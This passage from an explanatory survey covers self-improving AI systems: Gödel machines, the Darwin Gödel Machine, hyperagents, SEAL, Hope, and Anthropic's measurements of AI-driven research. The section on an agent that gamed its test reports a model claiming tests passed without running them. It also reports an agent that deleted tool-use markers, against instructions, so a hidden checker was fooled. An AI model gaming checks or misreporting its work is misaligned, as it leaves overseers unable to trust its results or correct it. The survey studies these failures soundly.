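This guarantee is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. The theorem guarantees only that switching is better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the original proof searcher. The result may not be the best possible program, and the machine may never find a rewrite. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong. For example, if an axiom wrongly puts the shops' closing time at nine, the machine may correctly derive from it that it can leave at 8.45, and then find the shops closed.

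Some useful proofs would be short. Schmidhuber imagines starting the machine with AIXItl, the limited version of AIXI, as its problem solver. AIXItl begins with an extremely long set-up phase in which it receives no reward. If the axioms make clear that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward, the machine could quickly prove that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. But this works only because the axioms completely describe a very simple world.

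### Why nobody has built a practical version

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine must therefore ignore helpful changes that it can't prove are helpful. In practice, it would also miss many whose proofs are too long for it to find.

A larger practical problem is describing the world exactly enough to prove anything about it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent built around a language model. More tools seem likely to help the agent, but this can't realistically be proved from axioms because it depends on the model's training and on the task. A testing tool designed for one set-up, for example, may confuse the agent in another.

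Schmidhuber answers worries about unprovable improvements by saying that people can't do much about such improvements either. This seems wrong, because engineers constantly improve programs by trying a change and seeing whether it works, usually without proving anything.

A more fundamental difficulty, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle, arises when the new version will be able to rewrite itself again. The old version has to prove that the new one will do well, which depends on changes that the new one has yet to make. The obvious proof has to show that the new version will change itself only after proving that the change is useful, and that whatever it proves is true. The old version can't show the second part if both versions use the same logic. By Löb's theorem (1955), a logic of this kind can prove "if this logic proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements that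 it can prove. If it could do so for "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. The old version could prove the second part for a new version with a weaker logic, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Schmidhuber wrote that his design takes care of later changes, because the machine makes its first change only after proving that it is useful for all the changes that follow. This describes what the machine would have to prove, but doesn't show that it could find a proof. A simple rewrite, such as a faster subroutine that doesn't change the rules for accepting proofs, probably avoids the problem, but replacing the proof searcher is much harder to justify.

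### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof. It works on coding agents, each made up of a language model with frozen weights and a Python harness. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Editing an agent's harness is a programming task, so an agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at improving itself.

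The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with this one, and repeats a cycle of selecting a parent, having it edit a copy of its own code, and testing the result. It selects parents at random, with weights given by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where α is the share of test problems the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the problems starts with a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only 20 per cent. The rule favours good agents but keeps returning to ones that have had few chances.

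OpenAI's o1 model then reads the record of a problem that the parent failed, along with the problem's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming request and carries it out on its own code. The new agent first attempts ten problems. The system adds it to the archive if it can still edit code and discards it otherwise. Promising agents go on to larger sets of up to 200 problems.

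Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, the agents' score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The best human-designed open-source agent with results checked by the benchmark's organisers scored 51 per cent on the same problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the agents' score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

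The improvements were sensible but fairly ordinary. Agents could now view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. One change made an agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the test files. Another had it produce several solutions and use a model to choose the best.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 problems cost $350 with SWE-bench and $5 with Polyglot, where the tests used a cheaper model.

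### How much the self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

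When the original agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11, so most of the gain came from trial and error by an unchanging editor. With improved agents making edits, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every edit. This suggests that the agents became better at modifying agents.

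The archive of earlier versions mattered even more. A variant that kept only its latest version had nothing to return to after a bad change, and it made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so always choosing the current best agent would have ignored those branches at the time.

Because o1's input included the hidden tests, some of the gain could have come from solutions that fitted only those problems. Zhang and colleagues read the changes and found no sign of this. They also moved the best SWE-bench agent's harness to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original harness. This is strong evidence that the changes also help models other than the one that made them.

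The Polyglot results are less encouraging. The system had developed its Polyglot agent using o3-mini to solve the problems. When the researchers substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original harness scored 32.0 per cent and the improved one 33.3. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6 and 36.8. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the gains are only about one point. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the original harness raised the score from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved. The system could not make that change itself because it could edit only the harness.

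### An agent that gamed its test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its text became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and a result for it without running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

The researchers had the harness record special markers whenever the model really used a tool. A checking program, hidden from the agents, then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results. Another scored 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking program found nothing even though the model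 still invented results.

The agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the checking code. Hiding the code helped, but an agent could still game the measure by not producing the evidence the code looked for. People discovered this by inspecting the agent's changes, which was possible with one suspicious score but would be difficult with thousands of complicated edits.

A Gödel machine could make the same mistake if its utility function rewarded the checker's score, because it could then prove that removing the markers would increase its utility.

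### Judging agents by their descendants

The best agent had low-scoring ancestors, so an agent's score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this mismatch, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It takes its name from Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity", a measure of how productive a whole line of agents is.

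Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine. No system can have that access, because the true value depends on agents that don't exist yet. But an estimate based on a few descendants can still be useful, whereas the Gödel machine can't use a partial proof. This makes the measure a more practical substitute for proof than an agent's own score.

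*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes Live-SWE-Agent, a later system that modifies its tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) proposes a "comparative evolution" method for coding agents.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent good at its task is also good at modifying itself. This is plausible for programming but not for most other work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses instructions written by people to decide what an agent should improve, and the agents can't change that step.

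A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other proposes and makes changes to the program, including to itself. If the program finds a better way to look for improvements, later versions built from it will use that method too.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for training a four-legged robot in simulation. They ran each method five times. The table gives the median scores on test problems the agents had not worked on.

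| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to each task by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.348 |

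The rise from 0 to 0.71 on paper decisions exaggerates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't answer in the required format, whereas tossing a coin would get about half the decisions right. Hyperagents' advantage over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant on either task, but it is useful that they did about as well without anyone adapting them.

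The robot test was a good check for overfitting. During development, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the test, they had to write reward functions for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine's often only made it stand tall.

The hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on Polyglot, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although people had designed the older system specifically for coding.

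### Better at improving

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had learned something general about improvement by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original version made no progress in the median run. Versions that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the part that makes changes produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that does the task.

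This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a program improved its own method of improvement. The starting score was again 0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from a simple fix. But the original version had 50 rounds to make the same fix and usually failed.

The useful inventions included a program that tracked scores across generations and a file of notes. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and the two should be combined. A later note recorded that the next attempt had overcorrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers. The hyperagents had changed how they used their experience, though the model's weights stayed the same.

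The advantage shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds in which every part of the program could change, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 on grading and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better methods helped the transferred hyperagents early on, but there is no good evidence that they raised the score the hyperagents could eventually reach. If self-improvement were accelerating, one would expect the gap to widen. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

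### What stayed fixed

In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the main hyperagent experiments, the agents did not control the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. The language models' weights were also frozen, so the agents could change how they used a model but could not improve the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that agents might one day rewrite the scripts that train their models, but did not try this because training is expensive.

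These systems therefore meet the version of the criterion that people meet, at least on a few narrow tasks, because they improve their methods while the machinery underneath stays the same. They don't meet Schmidhuber's version, in which every part of the software is open to change. Meeting either version would not be enough for general intelligence, since the best agent from the 2025 experiments still failed half of its programming problems and nobody had shown that it could do much else.

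Some of the restrictions may be temporary. In preliminary results from Zhang and colleagues, hyperagents modify the rule for choosing parents. Giving agents control of their own tests is riskier, because an agent that could edit its test could give itself full marks without improving. The Gödel machine can change its goals only by proving that the change is good by its existing goals. Agents that rely on testing have no comparable safeguard, so people still have to decide what counts as an improvement and keep the agents from changing that standard.

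## Language models that change their own weights or build their successors

Hyperagents could rewrite their harness but not the weights of the language model inside it. A language model might change its own weights by continuing to learn from experience while in use, as a person does in a job, or it might help to build the next model without changing its own weights.

### Why the weights stay fixed

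*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The model has only what it learned in training and the text in its current input, so without examples or saved notes in that text, it is the same as when it was released.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, but this takes a lot of computation and can erase old skills. Researchers call this loss of skills catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights shows how it happens. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, then adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Now we train it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second weight has no effect on this answer, because it multiplies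 0, so training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

With weights of 3 and −1, the model would have answered both questions correctly. Training on the old example along with the new one would have found these weights, but a large model has far too many skills to retrain them all after every conversation. Behrouz and colleagues add that a network has limited room, so it sometimes has to forget one thing to store another.

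Developers also have a practical reason to freeze the weights. Many people use the same copy of a model, so anything it learned from one of them would affect the others, and the developer would have to keep retesting it.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model, using a system called SEAL, to write the material used to update its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which is a list of statements that follow from the passage. The software trains the model on this list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Zweiger and colleagues compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

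A second loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software updated the model separately with each one and tested the result. It then trained the model to write more self-edits like the one that had helped most with each passage. The table shows how many questions a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after two rounds.

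| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after learning to write better ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, but training on restatements of it did. After the model learned to write better restatements, its own worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This learning added 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 with 200. The final scores are also low for an easy test. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could understand them when they were in its prompt, so saving each passage in a file for the model to read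 would probably have worked better.

In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. It could create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the size of each training step and the number of times to go through the examples. After learning to make these choices, it reached the right answer with 72.5 per cent of its self-edits, compared with 20 per cent before. It solved nothing when its weights stayed fixed. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so 72.5 per cent is 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

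SEAL did not solve the problem of forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model's weights on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. They had not trained it to preserve what it had already learned. The method is also slow. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

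*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better in future, which could in principle be any program. SEAL's model chooses only the training data and some settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. People also supplied the questions and answers used to judge the self-edits. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, complains that when developers adapt a general model by prompting it or training it further, they still choose the settings, so the human has been "moved, not removed". In SEAL, the model makes a few of those choices, but only from options that people specified.

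### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google, want to redesign language models so that some of their weights keep changing in use. They describe an ordinary model as having two extremes. Attention works out afresh how the words in the current text relate to each other, while most of the other weights never change after training. Their alternative is a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. Slower blocks retain information longer, so they may still have some of what a fast block has lost.

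Their model, Hope, combines this chain with a module that partly controls its own learning. The module updates its memory by this rule:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t \nabla L(M_{t-1}; k_t, \hat{v}_t)$$

M is the memory, a small set of weights. The module computes a label, k, from the current input, and a value, v̂, that the memory should return when it receives that label. The first term keeps a share α of the old memory and clears some of what it held under the same label (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a memory unchanged). The second term reduces L, the error between what the memory returns and v̂, in a step whose size depends on η. Engineers usually choose quantities like α and η, but in Hope the module computes them, along with v̂, using weights that change by the same rule. The rule stays fixed, and ordinary training sets the module's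 initial weights.

Behrouz and colleagues tested this approach by having models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English. When the models learned only one language, Hope did at least as well as ordinary in-context learning. When they learned one language after the other, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language results.

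This is encouraging evidence that updating at several speeds reduces interference, but two languages are much less than a person learns in a few years of work. The language models tested had at most 8 billion weights. Ordinary models also remained better at recalling details from a text, scoring 71.4 against 65.9 on one test. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

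### Whether saved notes count as learning

Storing information in notes takes less computation than changing a model's weights. A harness can save the notes, search them, and give the relevant ones to the model. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) agree that this greatly improves long interactions, but object that the memory "remains largely external to the model". They think cognition needs an internal state that keeps developing. They also argue that current systems can retrieve new information but don't reliably revise the beliefs that depend on it. For example, a model might read in its notes that a colleague has moved to Paris and still suggest meeting her for lunch in London.

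The opposing argument is that a capability definition ignores how a system is built, so it shouldn't matter where the system stores its memory. If a system does a job better on Friday because of what happened on Monday, it has learned something. People also rely on notebooks, and an engineer who looks up a measurement is still considered competent. Astra's notes helped it master unfamiliar games, and SEAL's results suggest that, for plain facts, saved text is currently more reliable than a change to the weights.

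Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as swimming. The model also has to reread them each time, and the language experiment showed that one body of text can interfere with another.

Akinrele and colleagues' point about beliefs is therefore a stronger objection than their point about location. A tester can check it by changing one fact in the notes and seeing whether the system changes its plans. If the plans change, the model and harness together have learned, although the model itself has not changed. This is self-modification only if the notes also improve how the system learns, as the hyperagents' notes did.

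The comparison with amnesia also raises the question of whether general intelligence requires lasting learning. A person who can no longer form new memories may still reason and converse well, so it would be odd to say she has lost her general intelligence. She would find most jobs very difficult, though, so lasting learning matters more under Gubrud's definition of AGI, which is about replacing people at work. Voss would also require it, because he wanted new learning to build on old.

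### How much of its own research Anthropic gives to Claude

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that a model builds its successor fully autonomously, and it does not claim to have reached this. In September 2026, it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

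Claude led 26 per cent of the work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. "Leads" is a slightly misleading name for level 4, because a person still decides what the task is.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced the figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 groups of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rater that was always too generous would inflate the figures for both months,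 so the rise is probably more reliable than the exact figures, as long as Anthropic used the same method throughout.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The job would then take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check what Claude does, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work.

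Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. The evidence that models can do the engineering is stronger. Tom's Hardware reports an internal test in which a model has to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

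Anthropic also compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research project with what a researcher had done. The models' suggestions were better in 64 per cent of 129 cases, but Anthropic had chosen those cases because the researcher's decision left room for improvement. A fair comparison would need to include decisions that were already good, since a model with poor judgement might suggest something worse.

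AI agents did less well at research in a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents produced two papers, and the original authors rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the original authors had worked on the same questions themselves and were well placed to judge the attempts.

OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern". The name suggests a system that works on tasks set by others. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

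### Whether AI has doubled the pace

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2x plausible.

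METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

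The result depends on some debatable choices. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR itself warns that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

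An acceleration can also have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, the pace would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, so the estimate doesn't imply that AI worked alone.

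Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them as much as 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees answered quickly and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly because a similar survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion.

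Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The assessment is still more credible than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the evidence and reached its own conclusions.

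### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, this doesn't have to lead to the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress accelerates. But if each one takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps doubling the speed of research.

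Nobody has good estimates of both numbers. METR found no evidence of important bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times. In one small example, hyperagents that had learned better methods of improvement soon lost most of their lead over those that started from scratch.

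Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. One problem with this extrapolation is that research can speed up without becoming more autonomous. Anthropic could double its pace again by giving researchers better assistants, while people still chose the problems and decided what to train.

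CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a more sceptical view, in which using AI for research is a mundane extension of existing software tools. That view is harder to hold if METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling, since ordinary tools rarely have so large an effect in a year. It is still correct in that people direct most of the work METR described.

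### What changes, and who changes it

| Case | What changes | What decides the change |
|---|---|---|
| A model with saved notes | The notes | The model and its harness |
| SEAL | The model's weights | The model chooses data and some settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest |
| Hope | Some of the weights, during use | A fixed rule whose targets and step sizes the model computes |
| Claude at Anthropic | The weights of later models | Anthropic's staff, with a great deal of help from Claude |

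Unlike AlphaZero, SEAL and Hope meet Schmidhuber's condition for a self-modifying policy, because part of how they learn depends on weights that their learning can change. Neither comes close to his stricter ideal, in which the program can rewrite every part of itself.

If the criterion is improving one's own methods of learning, as people do, SEAL meets it only partly. The model became better at writing its own training material, but only in a training programme that researchers ran, with answers they supplied. A student who finds out for herself that testing works better than rereading has improved her method with less help. Hope also meets the criterion only partly, because it adjusts how it learns as it reads, but by a rule that its designers wrote.

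When a version of Claude helps train its successor at Anthropic, its own weights stay the same and the result is a different network, also called Claude, so no single model modifies itself. Anthropic's staff make most of the important decisions in this process, which weakens the claim that the series of models is improving itself. If the whole company counts as the system, it does modify itself, but that would be true even if its engineers used no AI.

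Recursive self-improvement, in Anthropic's sense, would require Claude to take over those decisions as well. A model that built a better successor entirely by itself would satisfy the main step in Good's argument. But it would not have changed itself, so it would meet a definition that requires self-modification only if the successor counted as part of the same system.

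## Goal-directed behaviour in current AI agents

Anthropic's staff still decide what Claude should work on. An agent that did more of a job on its own would need goal-directedness as well as skill.

People use "goal-directed" to mean several things. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to arrange a conference dinner. If the assistant books a restaurant, she has pursued a goal she was given. If she also finds out who is vegetarian, she has inferred a goal that nobody stated. If she is still working on the dinner two weeks later, even though colleagues keep asking her to help with other work, she has kept to the goal over time. If the dinner had been her own idea, she would have set the goal herself.

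Definitions differ on whether a system must set its own goals. Lassiter and Bent include forming objectives in goal-directed behaviour, along with understanding and achieving them. Voss wanted learning to serve goals, but he allowed the goals to be "hard-wired", specified from outside or generated by the system. A system could therefore meet his definition without setting its own goals.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

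The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if its behaviour can be predicted well by treating it as though it had them. He called this approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. On Dennett's view, this is enough to say that the program has the goal of winning, whether or not it is conscious.

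The view needs some limit, because anyone can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. Someone could say that a stone lies still because it wants to, but this doesn't help predict what the stone will do next.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It compares the accuracy of two ways of predicting a system's decisions: assuming that the system pursues a particular goal, and guessing at random.

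$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". π is the system's actual behaviour, and U is a utility function, which gives each outcome a value according to the goal. D is a decision, s_D is the information available to the system at that point, and n_D is the number of options. Π_U is a set of imaginary agents that cover every possible degree of success at the goal and otherwise act as randomly as they can. The formula uses the imaginary agent, π′, that best predicts the real system, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

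In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability this agent gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves just as well.

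The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. A program that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

Easy goals also produce low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small grid, even a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because an agent without that goal would also be more likely to end up there. A low score therefore means there is little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one. The calculation may also be too slow for anything much larger than the grids they tried.

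### A language model that liked keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, on mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in all 100 attempts, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. Someone who assumed that its goal was to reach that square could have predicted almost everything it did.

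The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. These moves could reflect a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or the model could have learned from human writing that keys usually matter.

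Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle what a system's goals are. A system that keeps failing may lack ability rather than motivation, and one that behaves well may do so as a means to another goal. They therefore trained small programs, called probes, to extract information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. So some of its wrong turns may reflect mistakes about where things were, which a purely behavioural measure would count as weaker pursuit of the goal.

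### Separating effort from ability

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent credit for achieving goals, so a weak agent that does its best can get the same score as a strong one that doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately. They asked how much of what a model could achieve, given its abilities, it actually achieves:

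$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result of fully using its abilities} - \text{result of acting at random}}$$

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are typically off by about 10 per cent. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15.0 centimetres on average, the model measures well enough to reach 17.4, and its towers average 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15.0) ÷ (17.4 − 15.0) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

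To find out what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested its abilities one at a time, for example by asking only for the height of a single block. They then used its typical errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the full task. There were three other tasks:

- The model divides blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height.
- It also builds the towers, while the software randomly changes some of its actions and sometimes interrupts with text from Wikipedia.
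- It does all this without being told the heights.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks with three, four and five blocks. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building. Three of its readings were over 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be, so those blocks were worth measuring again.

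GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. It therefore scored lower for goal-directedness than some models that were worse at building. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when told to "really go for it", and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

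Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal quite effectively while neglecting the one in the prompt, rather than being lazy. People make similar tradeoffs when they save energy.

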